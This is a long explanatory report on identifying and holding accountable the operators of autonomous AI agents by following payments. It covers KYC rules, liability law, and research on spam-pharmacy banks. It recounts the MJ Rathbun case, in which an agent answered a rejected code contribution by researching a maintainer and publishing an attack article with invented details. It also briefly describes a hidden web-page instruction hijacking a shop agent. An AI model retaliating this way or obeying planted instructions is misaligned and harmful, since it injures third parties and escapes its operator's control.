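# Following the money to hold the operators of autonomous AI agents accountable

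## Where an agent's money leaves records

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions over many steps with little or no human approval of each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it and controls its accounts and instructions. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two divide the work. The human user sets the goal, and the agent works out the means, which may include recruiting other AI systems, starting transactions and making payments. When an agent does harm, whether the operator intended it or something went wrong, those harmed will want to know who the operator is. Payment records are one place to look, since almost any agent costs money to run and many earn it.

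Apart from the money trail, a victim seldom has much evidence of who operates an agent. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) defines "agent attribution" as establishing which operator's account is behind an agent's observed act, and attributes the difficulty to evidence being split between the model provider and the victim. Many of the most capable agents send their requests to a model provider, a company that runs an AI model on its own servers and charges for access. The agent's program uses an API key, a secret code that charges the use to one account. The provider can log each request's input, output, time, session and account, but it doesn't see what the agent then does in the world, which is all the victim sees. Someone whom a romance-scam agent has courted for weeks knows the invented persona and perhaps a phone number, neither of which points to a model provider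 or to one of its customers.

Human criminals also hide behind accounts, and Chocron and colleagues do not think agents are inherently more anonymous than people. Investigators already combine platform records, server logs, financial trails and court orders to trace an offence to a person, and this works for a single incident. Chocron and colleagues worry about volume, because each incident needs its own investigation across several organisations, and agents can produce incidents much faster than that. As a shortcut, they propose planting a distinctive marker in something the agent will read and asking the provider to search its logs for it. This requires the agent to still be active and reading. A payment record, by contrast, already exists when the harm comes to light, and the law requires banks to keep some of their information for years.

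### Four points at which money changes hands

In a hypothetical case, an operator sets an agent to run an online shop for reconditioned phones that do not exist. The agent builds the site, places advertisements, answers questions at any hour and takes orders. The buyers see a shop and an email address, and after a few weeks their phones have not arrived.

The cost of running an agent goes mainly to model access and rented servers. The model provider and the server company each keep a billing record listing the name on the account, the payment method, the amounts, the times and the network addresses from which the customer connected. The name may be false, but a payment card leads to the bank that issued it, which probably checked its customer more carefully. The model provider's log of requests can also tie a paying account to what the agent was working on at a given minute. An operator can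 avoid the model provider's records by downloading an open-weight model, which anyone can run without an account at a model provider. If a hosting company runs the model for the operator, the requests still pass through someone's account. Chocron and colleagues' method does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, where the requests pass through no account.

The agent also spends somebody's money on a web address, advertising space and a phone number for the phone shop. Each seller records what the agent bought, when, and with which card or wallet, and the company that issued the card or wallet may know who funds it. These purchases are easier to connect to the harm than the server bill is, because a buyer who has lost money can give the shop's web address, and the company that sold the address can look up who paid for it.

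Income is what the operation earns, here from the buyers. This is the only one of the four points where the victim is a party to the payment, so the trail starts with the victim's bank statement. The acquiring bank, which accepts card payments on behalf of the seller, has a record of the identity the seller gave, how much it took and where the money went. Other harmful operations earn money from advertisers or from platforms that pay for views and plays, in which case the advertising company or platform has the equivalent payout record.

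Cash-out is the step at which income becomes money the operator can spend. The shop's takings go to a bank account, and from there perhaps to a second account, a cash machine or a crypto exchange. Each institution along the way holds its customer's details and a list of transfers in and out. An operator can rent a server under a false name, but will eventually want access to the money, so cash-out is hard to avoid. It also often happens abroad. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that writes the rules against money laundering, spent six years considering a plan to collect identifying information on much smaller transfers across US borders and on crypto transfers. It dropped the plan in November 2026, according to Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*.

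Not every agent passes all four points. One that harasses or spies may earn nothing, so investigators can follow only its running costs and purchases. That was the case when an agent attacked a software maintainer, and nobody could name the operator.

### The card payment and the bank's file on the seller

The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024) lists five parties to a card payment: the customer, the customer's bank (the issuing bank), the card network, the seller and the seller's bank (the acquiring bank). Other firms sometimes pass data between them. When a buyer enters a card number on the phone shop's site, a processing firm sends the details to the acquiring bank. The acquiring bank routes them over the network to the issuing bank, as the Congressional Research Service's *How the Credit Card Competition Act of 2023 Could Affect Consumers*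 explains. The issuing bank checks the account and approves or refuses the payment. If it approves, the answer goes back to the shop, which confirms the order.

The seller has not received any money yet. According to Chase, the US bank, the seller next sends its approved payments in a batch to the processor, and they pass through the card network to the issuing bank. The issuing bank charges a fee and transfers the funds to the seller's bank, known as the acquirer, typically within 24 to 48 hours, and the acquirer then credits the seller. In Britain, according to the Payment Systems Regulator, the acquirer pays the seller the same day or later, depending on their contract. The buyer does not deal with the acquirer and is unlikely to know which bank it is. The issuing bank and the network can find out because they handled the payment, so a complaint can go back through them to the acquirer,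 the one institution that has a contract with the seller.

What that institution knows depends largely on know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require a business to establish who its customers are before or while serving them. The US rule for banks, *Customer identification program requirements for banks* in the eCFR (the online text of the federal regulations), requires a bank to obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. A US person must give a taxpayer number, but a foreigner may give a passport number instead. The bank must then verify the customer's identity, using documents such as a driving licence or other means such as a credit agency's data, until it can form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer".

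That standard falls short of certainty. A bank may also verify the customer's identity "within a reasonable time after the account is opened", and let the customer use the account meanwhile on terms it has set out beforehand. A shop that trades for a fortnight could in principle empty its account before the bank finishes checking. The bank must still keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes, and its notes on the documents and checks for five years after making them. The rule applies to banks, so it doesn't cover companies that sell model access or server time.

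The phone shop's account may well be in a company's name. In that case, according to FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), the bank must also "obtain, verify, and record" the identities of the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that US bank examiners use, lists these as every individual who owns 25 percent or more of the company, plus one person who controls it. The bank therefore records between one and five names. If five partners each own a fifth, none reaches the threshold, and the bank need record only the person the company names as in control.

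In February 2026 FinCEN lightened this duty by no longer requiring banks to repeat the check at every new account. Banks must now make it when a company opens its first account, when they learn facts that cast doubt on the earlier information, or when their own risk procedures require it. On 17 November FinCEN proposed writing this relief into the rule. The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number for an owner in place of a Social Security number, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Sanneh's *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (2026) notes that the US government has stopped collecting most ownership data itself. For many companies, the bank's file may now be the best record of who owns them.

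### A name, a cut-off and a judgment

An investigation that follows the money can identify the person or organisation that controls an agent, lead to the closure of the accounts through which the operation spends or earns, or lead to a court judgment that a particular defendant is liable or guilty. Reports of successful investigations often treat these outcomes as one.

Cutting off an operator, identifying them and winning a judgment against them can each happen without the others. A model provider that finds the responsible account can warn the customer, or slow, suspend or end the service, without knowing who the customer really is. An acquiring bank can drop the phone shop in the same way. The operator may be back next week with another account. A company that announces it has banned an operation may therefore know little more about the people behind it than a card number. A bank may produce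 a real name that leads to no judgment, because the person lives beyond the court's reach or has nothing worth suing for. A court can also award damages against the company that held the shop's account while the operator who used the company remains unknown.

That last possibility arises because the account holder, the operator and the person at fault may be three different people. If a student opened the phone shop's bank account for a small fee and handed over the password, the bank's file names the student, who has never heard of the agent. In another case, an honest shop's agent might visit a supplier's page on which somebody has hidden an instruction, obey it and send the customers' details to a stranger. The billing record then leads to the operator, who meant no harm, while the chief culprit is whoever planted the instruction. The operator may still have been careless, and so may the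 firm that built the shop's software. Reed and colleagues distinguish the developer who trains a model, the deployer who adapts it, the user who puts it to work and the recipient who feels the effect, and argue that none of them fully understands how the system works. A payment record shows who paid, but other evidence is needed to show who gave the instructions, and a legal argument to show who should have acted differently.

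### Thin identity

In *How to Count AIs*, the legal scholars Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) distinguish "thin" from "thick" identification. Thin identification, which provides the link a victim needs, ties every action an AI takes to a human principal, the person on whose behalf it acts. Thick identification is the harder job of sorting AI systems themselves into separate, lasting units with stable goals, so that the law could one day penalize an AI directly. A money trail bears on thin identification, which the scholars compare with know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking.

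Thin identity matters for accidents as much as for crimes, they argue, because a court cannot judge whether somebody was negligent until it knows which system acted and who sent it. They also expect resistance, since everyone who uses an agent runs some risk of liability and even a well-meaning operator would, other things equal, prefer that the agent's acts be hard to trace. An operator can hide by starting another copy of a model, which they describe as "millions of times easier" than stealing a person's identity or manufacturing a corporate one.

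Perhaps the best reason to look at payments is that an agent can be copied at almost no cost, while cards, bank accounts and companies cannot, and a thousand copies may run on one bill. Arbel and colleagues stress that an AI cannot run without computing power. They propose a new kind of company, run by AIs but owned by identifiable humans. An act would be legally valid only if the company's digital certificate accompanied it. No such register exists for the phone shop, but its payment records can partly substitute for one after the event. The server bill shows who rented a machine, but other evidence, such as the hosting company's logs, is still needed to show that the shop ran on it.

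They also acknowledge that thin identity achieves little alone. The principal may be dead, abroad, hard to find or "judgment-proof" (too poor for a judgment to be worth having). Even a solvent principal within reach may have taken reasonable care and not foreseen what the agent did.

### What the law asks once an operator is found

The legal question is fairly easy for the operator of the fake phone shop, because the fraud was the goal. It is harder for an honest operator whose agent did something unexpected. In California, as in many places, people are liable for their wilful acts and for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care. People who use human agents or machines are not liable for everything that goes wrong. According to Reed and colleagues, their responsibility depends on what was foreseeable and what precautions they took. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that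 an identified operator may disclaim conduct they neither directed nor foresaw, and that if liability depends on how much control operators exercise, they could escape it by exercising less. It also reports a proposal by the legal scholar Noam Kolt to divide liability among those who design, deploy and use an agent, according to each one's ability to prevent the harm and resources to repair it.

California no longer lets defendants rely on one version of the disclaimer. *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which added a section to the state's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026, forbids any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff to argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Defendants can still raise every other defence, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that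 somebody else was partly to blame. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had feared that courts would read the ban as excluding all evidence about the AI, and late amendments in the Senate clarified which evidence a defendant could still present.

The practical change may be small. The California Senate Rules Committee's floor analysis, *AB 316* (2025), found no defendant who had won with the argument. It cites a failed attempt in Canada, where Air Canada told a tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay the misled passenger $812.02 in damages and fees. An operator in California can still argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen what the agent did, and a plaintiff must still prove that the operator's conduct caused the loss.

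The statute also presupposes that the plaintiff has somebody to sue. Anita Srinivasan, writing in 2026 about agents that hand tasks to one another, points out that it presupposes one AI system with one identifiable chain of people behind it. If one company's agent passes a job to a second company's agent, which calls on a third, it is possible that no human chose the combination, and the statute does not settle which company is responsible. Most of these handovers are not logged. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record of each one, showing which agent acted, what instructions it was given and who built it.

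## An agent that attacked a software maintainer, and an operator nobody could name

In February 2026 an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in Python. Shambaugh couldn't find out who ran the agent. The operator wrote to him six days later but didn't give a name. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the operator and the underlying model as unidentified on its *OpenClaw* page.

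### The rejected code and the article

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model work unattended on a person's computer and across the internet. On 10 February it used GitHub, the site where matplotlib is developed, to propose replacing one numerical function in the project's code with a faster one. According to the agent's blog post, *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), it first replaced all 52 uses of the function across 20 files, and the automated checks failed almost immediately. It then cut the change to three places where the swap was safe and measured a 36 percent speed-up.

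Shambaugh closed the request. The project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved, and the task was labeled "Good first issue", as the programmer Willison (2026) noted. Maintainers reserve such tasks for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing this one up than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth accepting from anyone.

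The agent's log of what followed, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), has a section headed "Counterattack". The agent searched Shambaugh's GitHub history, found that the project had accepted a 25 percent speed-up from him, and published an article of about 1,100 words accusing him of hypocrisy and prejudice. It then posted the link under the closed request. Shambaugh (2026) writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent also looked for personal information about him elsewhere online and presented invented details as fact.

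The agent apologized the next day, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Its article stayed up, and it went on submitting code to other projects. Shambaugh wrote in a second post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. These appeared mostly where people had linked to the agent's blog instead of his account of what happened.

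A reader showed Shambaugh how to extract the agent's activity from GitHub. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hostile article appeared eight hours into that period.

In a message, the operator called the project a social experiment. They had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, set its own reminders, and blog about its work so they could follow it without getting messages. When the agent reported a comment, they usually told it to reply without consulting them. They denied ordering the article or reading it before it was published, and said that when the agent reported the angry reaction, they had only told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally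 harmed you, I apologize."

### How far the agent acted alone

Shambaugh estimates a 75 percent chance that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator's instruction or approval, a 20 percent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 percent chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent or produced it by prompting a chatbot by hand.

Part of his evidence that the agent acted autonomously is that the research and long posts came too quickly for a person working by hand. Every step also went through GitHub's command-line tool, which such agents routinely use. The operator's message differs in style from the agent's posts. It rambles, has spelling mistakes and uses a different apostrophe character. The apology and the lack of further attacks would also be odd for a troll.

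Shambaugh is less sure how the agent became so combative. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality in a text file called SOUL.md, which both the operator and the agent can edit. Rathbun's file included "Don't stand down" and a misspelt line calling the agent a scientific programming god. The misspelling suggests a person wrote that line, while other lines read as if a model wrote them. The operator did not know when some of the lines had appeared.

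The case that the operator directed the attack rests largely on how little anyone can verify. The operator could have invented the SOUL.md file and messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours. They also waited six days before coming forward, and may have wanted attention. To support the 5 percent scenario, Shambaugh cites the lack of any precedent for such an attack and a Tsinghua University estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

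These odds are one careful victim's judgment. The 59 hours are strong evidence against a lone human at a keyboard, but they hardly help to decide between an agent acting alone and an agent following orders, since either would work through the night. A model provider's log might help decide, because any order to attack Shambaugh would have reached the model as part of its input, and the provider serving the agent at that hour would have received it. The provider's billing record might also have named the operator.

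### Who held the records

The operator disclosed that the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and that they switched between models from several providers. The other details in the table below are inferences from how such services usually work.

| Holder | What it probably had | Why it might not give a name |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | Email address, login times, network addresses | A free account needs no payment card |
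| Email company | Recovery address or phone number, network addresses | The details may be false |
| X, the social network | The account used to join Moltbook | Moltbook accepted unverified X accounts |
| Server company | Name, payment method, network addresses | No bill exists if the machine was at home |
| Internet provider | The subscriber behind a network address | The log may have expired, or the operator may have hidden the address |
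| Each model provider | Billing record, log of requests | The victim does not know which companies to ask |

Each company could search its own records without anyone's permission. Police could demand the records if they suspected a crime, but Shambaugh would have needed a court's help to get them. He wrote that finding out whose computer runs such an agent is "impossible", which was true for a blogger with no legal powers but probably overstates the difficulty for a court. He does not mention a subpoena in his posts. He asked GitHub to preserve the agent's account as a public record, and he declined to publish clues he had found to the operator's location and demographic because he did not want a witch hunt.

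The operator reported using several model providers so that no one company would have the full picture. Suppose one company's model read Shambaugh's rejection, a second company's searched his history and a third's wrote the article. The first company would see an ordinary dispute over code, and the second would see a search of public pages. Only the third would see an attack, perhaps without the events that led to it. Because no company could see the others' logs, none could easily recognize a campaign.

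The separation was probably not that clean. A model needs the agent's instructions and notes to continue the work, so each new provider probably received some of the history. Switching providers also hides the operator's identity less effectively than it hides the agent's conduct. Every paid account creates another billing record, and one accurate record would be enough to identify the operator. The victim's difficulty is finding the right company. Chocron and colleagues' proposal to plant a marker and search providers' logs for it might have helped, since the agent was still reading replies.

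### Suing a person without a name

American courts let a plaintiff sue an unknown person under a placeholder such as John Doe. The victim files a complaint that describes the article and the account that published it, then asks the judge for permission to gather evidence before naming the defendant. If the judge agrees, the victim's lawyer sends GitHub a subpoena, a legal demand for its records. GitHub may supply only an email address and network addresses, in which case the lawyer has to subpoena the email company and whichever firm controls the network addresses. If one of those companies has a subscriber record or a payment card that leads to a person, the victim adds the name to the complaint and the main lawsuit can begin.

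Suing GitHub would probably fail, because section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most claims over what their users publish. The federal Stored Communications Act lets email companies give a private litigant a customer's details but generally not the contents of messages. It is less clear how far the Act covers instructions sent to a model. A victim might therefore learn who paid for the agent before learning what that person told it to do. Once the operator is a named defendant, the victim can demand the instructions from them directly.

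Judges require more than a filed complaint before they unmask an anonymous speaker. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court required the plaintiff to try to notify the anonymous poster, identify the exact statements they were suing over and produce evidence for each part of the claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the case against the poster's right to speak anonymously. Delaware's Supreme Court adopted a simpler test in *Doe v. Cahill* (2005) and refused to unmask a person who had attacked a town councilman online.

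Shambaugh calls the article defamatory, but he might not pass such a test. Defamation requires a false statement of fact, and calling somebody insecure is mostly opinion. A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, asked whether the article contained any false statement of fact. Shambaugh's best evidence would be the invented details he found in it. The same commenter suggested that his blog posts and interviews might make him a limited public figure, who must prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. That would be hard to prove against an operator who never read the article. The suggestion is doubtful, though, because the Supreme Court held in *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979) that defendants cannot gain this defence by making someone a public figure through their own attack.

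Filing fees usually come to a few hundred dollars. Lawyers cost perhaps several thousand dollars for a short series of unopposed subpoenas, and tens of thousands if the operator hires a lawyer to resist them. The process can take months, during which companies delete old network logs, and many states allow only a year to sue for defamation. Getting records held abroad may require a foreign court's help.

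Someone who lost a job over an agent's accusations might reasonably pay this cost, but a thousand people who were each the subject of one nasty article would not, even if their combined harm were larger. They could share the cost if they knew that one operator was behind all the articles, but they would be suing to find that out. In his second post, Shambaugh imagines one person using a hundred agents to harm thousands of people, and lawsuits by individual victims would be a poor remedy for that.

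Some plaintiffs sue unnamed people in bulk. Strike 3 Holdings, an American company that owns pornographic films, has brought thousands of such cases over illegal downloads. It can reuse the same complaint, it usually needs only one record from one internet provider, and copyright law allows damages of at least $750 per work without proof of loss. A victim of harassment by an agent has none of these advantages.

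### Harm that earns nothing

Unlike the fake phone shop, Rathbun took no money and demanded none, so Shambaugh had no payment to trace. The agent also published its blog for free, using GitHub's web hosting.

That leaves the running costs. The agent later commented that its operator had told it not to "waste tokens arguing" with maintainers. Model providers usually charge by the token, a unit of text. Shambaugh thought the comment confused and gave it little weight, but it fits an operator who was paying for model access by use. Such payments would identify somebody only if an investigator first found the provider and then connected an account there to the agent.

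The one possible money trail was a crypto coin called RATHBUN, which somebody created within an hour or two of the story spreading on Hacker News. Its price rose and collapsed as in a pump-and-dump, where early holders promote a coin and sell before it falls. Shambaugh thinks opportunistic third parties more likely made the coin, but he lists it among the reasons to suspect the operator because it offered a motive for staging the attack.

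The timing supports him, because by then anyone reading the news could have launched the coin without access to the agent. Tracing the proceeds might well have led to a real person, but probably a speculator who had never spoken to the operator. The coin would be useful evidence only if something linked it to the operator, for example if the wallet that created it had also paid for the agent's server.

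An agent that demanded money to take an article down would be easier to trace, because the victim could give investigators the bank account or wallet address where the payment was to be sent. An operator who only wants to hurt somebody, or who isn't paying attention, never has to collect a payment.

### Whether operators should be traceable

Shambaugh bases his case for traceability on reputation. People hesitate to publish lies under their own names because others can hold it against them, but this deterrent doesn't work on an agent that its operator can copy or discard. He could compare the attack with an error by Ars Technica, a technology news site, which covered his story using quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologized. Readers knew whom to blame in that case, but nobody could put the same pressure on Rathbun's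 operator, who left the agent running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh wants rules that identify AI agents, make their owners traceable and hold operators liable, and he wants platforms to be required to enforce them.

A long tradition of anonymous publishing weighs against this. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court sided with a woman whom Ohio had fined for handing out unsigned leaflets against a school tax, and treated anonymity as a protection for unpopular speakers. An employee exposing a company's misconduct may need the same protection, and might well use an agent to publish. A register of who runs which agent could leak, or a government could use it to find its critics. The operator of a harmless agent could also face an angry crowd, as Shambaugh recognized when he chose not to publish his clues.

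He also showed that some questions can be answered without knowing the operator's name. Before the operator came forward, he invited them to write anonymously and prove they controlled the agent by posting a unique key on one of its accounts. Such a key shows that the writer can use the account, but it doesn't verify their story or identify anyone a court could summon.

AI Frontiers describes a workshop proposal that would go further. An agent's operator would register with a third party and receive a pseudonymous identifier for the agent, similar to a licence plate. A site could see that someone was responsible for the agent without learning who. In a case like Shambaugh's, a court could then send one demand to the registry instead of subpoenaing a series of companies based on the victim's guesses.

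Much of the objection to traceability is to names that anyone can see, and a sealed register would keep them private. The register could still leak or be abused by officials, so the rules for opening it would matter a great deal. The test in *Dendrite* is a plausible starting point, because it requires evidence of harm before a speaker loses their anonymity. Enforcement looks harder, because sites would have to turn away unregistered agents, and an operator could avoid registration by presenting the agent as a human. Rathbun's operator, who by their own account meant no harm, might have registered if GitHub had required it, but someone planning a smear campaign would have good reason not to.

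## Spam pharmacies and the few banks that served them

Unlike Rathbun's operator, the people who advertised cheap Viagra by spam email around 2010 were after money. They could hide their names and computers, but they earned nothing until a customer paid by card. Researchers in California traced most of the trade to a handful of acquiring banks, and brand owners and card networks then began closing the sellers' accounts. The sellers had automated much of their business, though without AI agents, and few other attempts to stop an online operation through its payments have produced as much data.

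Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, recalls in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011) that years of technical success against worms and viruses had not made the internet noticeably safer. He was reading a history of the drug war at the time, and concluded that computer security researchers understood their opponents' economics as poorly as governments had understood the economics of drug dealers.

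### From a spam email to a sale

By 2010 spammers seldom ran the shops they advertised. They worked on commission for an affiliate programme, a business that supplied the web pages, took the payments and arranged for a supplier to post the goods. The spammer typically kept 30 to 50 percent of each sale. One programme could run thousands of sites under many brand names.

*Click Trajectories*, a 2011 paper by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traces one such email and the purchase that followed. A botnet, or network of hijacked computers, sent the email on 27 October 2010. The link used a web address from a Russian registrar, a machine in China directed the browser to the site, and a machine in Brazil served the pages. The shop belonged to a programme based in Russia, and its payment page came from a computer in Turkey. The acquiring bank was Azerigazbank, in Baku, Azerbaijan. Ten days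 later the goods arrived from Chennai, in India.

### From 120 orders to three banks

Levchenko and colleagues wanted to know how many sellers shared each of these services. From August to October 2010, they collected nearly a billion links from seven outside spam feeds and from spam-sending malware they ran on their own machines. Many were junk, because one botnet had filled its messages with millions of made-up web addresses to spoil the blacklists. The researchers' software visited web domains that accounted for 98 percent of the links.

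The researchers then worked out which shops belonged together. Their software broke each page's code into four-character pieces and grouped two pages if the pieces they shared made up at least about three quarters of all the different pieces found in either (a Jaccard index of about 0.75). The researchers used keywords such as Viagra, Rolex and Microsoft to pick out the shops selling drugs, replica luxury goods and software. Finally, they wrote patterns by hand to match the groups to affiliate programmes, using details of the page code, discussions on underground forums and their own purchases. They found 45 programmes behind 69,002 domains. Thirty sold pharmaceuticals or herbal remedies, ten sold replicas and five sold software.

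None of this revealed the banks, so the researchers attempted 120 purchases, using a new prepaid Visa card for each and an internet connection that appeared to be near the delivery address. The card issuer authorised 76 of the payments, and 56 settled, meaning that the money moved. Almost half of the failed orders were with a single programme, which had probably grown suspicious of so many orders. The researchers bought only non-prescription remedies, replicas, and software they already had a licence to use, and no programme received more than $277. The issuer then gave them its transaction records, which included the acquiring bank's identification number.

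Levchenko and colleagues counted 13 acquiring banks, although their list has 14 names. To estimate each bank's share of the trade, they weighted the programmes by the volume of spam advertising them and assumed that all of a programme's sites used the same bank. Their orders confirmed this assumption with two exceptions. By this measure, three banks handled payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods. Azerigazbank handled over 60 percent, and the other two banks were in Latvia and in St Kitts and Nevis. These shares are based on spam volume, and a programme that sends a lot of spam may sell little.

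A feud between two programmes later made it possible to check this against actual sales. People on or sympathetic to each side leaked the other's records. Some of these reached the journalist Brian Krebs, who writes in KrebsOnSecurity's *PharmaLeaks* (2012) that he gave them to McCoy, Pitsillidis and colleagues. Their paper, also called *PharmaLeaks*, analyses the books of three programmes, with sales of over $185 million. Two of these, GlavMed and SpamIt, shared an owner and had tried 21 payment providers, the firms that connect sellers to acquiring banks. Three of the providers handled 84 percent of the two programmes' revenue. The owners kept only about 10 to 20 percent of sales after costs, so even a short interruption in payments could be expensive. The third programme, RX-Promotion, made a loss in at least one month when it could not take payments for controlled drugs.

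### Why a bank is harder to replace than a web address

Domain registration was also concentrated, with a single Russian registrar, NauNet, having registered almost 40 percent of the spam-advertised domains. The figures from Levchenko and colleagues in this table indicate that a seller who lost a registrar had different options from one who lost a bank.

| Service | Largest supplier's share | Alternatives | What a replacement took |
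|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | Almost 40% of domains | About 900 accredited registrars | Under $1 for many domains bought in bulk |
| Web host | Over 10% of web servers | Thousands of hosting companies and millions of hijacked computers | As little as $30 a month for a host that ignored complaints |
| Acquiring bank | Over 60% of spam-advertised goods | Thousands of banks, but few that knowingly accepted such sellers | Setup fees and a wait of five days to several weeks |

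Savage's team had learned from an earlier experiment that registrars are easy to replace. The team had copied a spam pharmacy's site to count how many people tried to buy. After receiving complaints, the registrar, GoDaddy, began suspending the team's domains. The team moved to another registrar, where Savage spent almost two hours on the phone persuading the fraud department that the project was genuine research.

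*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) explains why a bank is slower to accept a seller. Customers can dispute a card payment months after making it, and if the seller has vanished, the acquiring bank bears the loss. A bank or payment provider that accepts risky sellers may therefore charge them 10 percent or more of each sale, while an ordinary shop might pay under 2 percent. It also commonly holds back a tenth of their takings for three to six months, and a seller who loses the account may also lose that money.

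It is unclear how narrow the bottleneck was. Levchenko and colleagues kept ordering for four months after their main study and saw only one new bank, also in Azerbaijan, which they took as evidence that few banks were willing to take this business. But three of the largest programmes had moved to it from Azerigazbank at about the same time, apparently without much trouble. A programme needed only one willing bank at a time, and there was usually another to try. Over two years, McCoy and colleagues found 30 banks processing payments for pharmacies and software sellers, five of them only briefly.

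Levchenko and colleagues doubted that pressing the acquiring banks would work quickly, partly because the sales might be legal where those banks were. They proposed instead that American issuing banks refuse certain payments to a blacklist of acquiring banks. A few test purchases a month could keep the list current, and the issuers could update it faster than a seller could find a new bank. American card issuers had already blocked some gambling payments in a similar way. Brand owners and card networks pressed the acquiring banks anyway.

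### Complaints that closed accounts

Under the system that took shape in 2011, a brand owner buys a counterfeit from a suspect site and sends the evidence to the card network. The network identifies the acquiring bank and tells it to deal with the seller. A bank that does nothing faces fines and can eventually lose the right to serve any sellers. In June 2011 Visa classified online pharmacies as high-risk and required banks taking on new ones as clients to have $100 million in equity capital. That September the International AntiCounterfeiting Coalition, a brand owners' association, announced a shared portal for complaints.

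McCoy and colleagues could see the results because they were still placing orders. Over two years they attempted 676 orders with 40 programmes, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained details of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account named in the complaint disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then compared their next attempt to buy from the same programme with their next attempt after an account had gone out of use without a known complaint.

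| Next attempt to buy from the programme | No known complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No later purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints evidently made programmes lose their banks, but it is much less clear that they put programmes out of business (last row). Among software sellers, all later purchases failed in 6 of 16 cases after a complaint, against 8 of 44 without one. Among pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 and 26 of 141, so a complaint made no visible difference to survival. The numbers are small, and the accounts without complaints may have closed because of other pressure from banks.

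The software result is probably due largely to one large software maker, which complained about every programme selling its products and about each new account those programmes opened. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. "The sun is setting on the OEM era," wrote a participant in a Russian-language forum, using the trade's term for counterfeit software. A week later somebody there reported that all the programmes had closed, though at least two had not. McCoy and colleagues think the complaints worked because they were persistent, since even a bank that specializes in risky sellers doesn't want a client who is certain to bring a complaint.

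Pharmacies recovered more easily. PharmCash, a modest-sized programme, had accounts at banks in Mauritius and Georgia when complaints arrived in mid-November 2011. It lost both accounts within two months, but soon had a new one at each bank. After another round of complaints, it moved to two banks in China. McCoy and colleagues ordered only about once a month, so they could not time such recoveries exactly, but they estimate that replacing a banking relationship takes weeks. In many cases, a programme could also lose more than $1 million that the old bank held back.

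It is harder to tell whether people received less spam as a result. According to KrebsOnSecurity, spam had recently fallen to a historic low as a share of email but had been rising slowly since April 2012. SpamIt had closed in 2010, before the complaints began, and the authorities and security companies had disabled several botnets, so the payment campaign can account for only part of the fall.

### Screening the buyers and disguising the sales

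A test purchase reveals the bank only if the seller charges the card, so programmes began screening customers. Fourteen pharmacy programmes held orders until they telephoned the buyer. Others asked for a scan of the buyer's driving licence or payment card, and one demanded a prescription after its operator complained about test purchases. Some refused cards from the issuers that the researchers used. The 4RX programme stopped offering Visa payments to visitors from the United States but still offered them to visitors from Europe.

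To evade the brand owners, sellers began asking customers for proof of identity, and many customers declined. One affiliate reported that only about 10 percent of orders were going through after the programme began requiring photo identification. The evasion thus prevented some of the sales that the brand owners were trying to stop.

A cheaper method was to avoid complaints from brand owners, because the network would act only on those. Two software programmes removed the complaining company's products, continued to sell counterfeits of other companies' software, and kept their banks. Some pharmacies replaced the name Viagra with the generic name, sildenafil citrate, and gambled that customers would recognize it.

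Other programmes disguised the payments. Each card payment includes a code for the seller's type of business, and in 2010 about 90 percent of the pharmacy payments had the right one, since banks faced heavy fines for miscoding. After Visa singled out the pharmacy codes for scrutiny, sellers began to use the codes for grocers or cosmetics shops. In the last two months of the study, close to 70 percent of the payments had the wrong code. Two programmes put sales through an online wallet company's account, and a software seller used a Spanish car rental agency's account.

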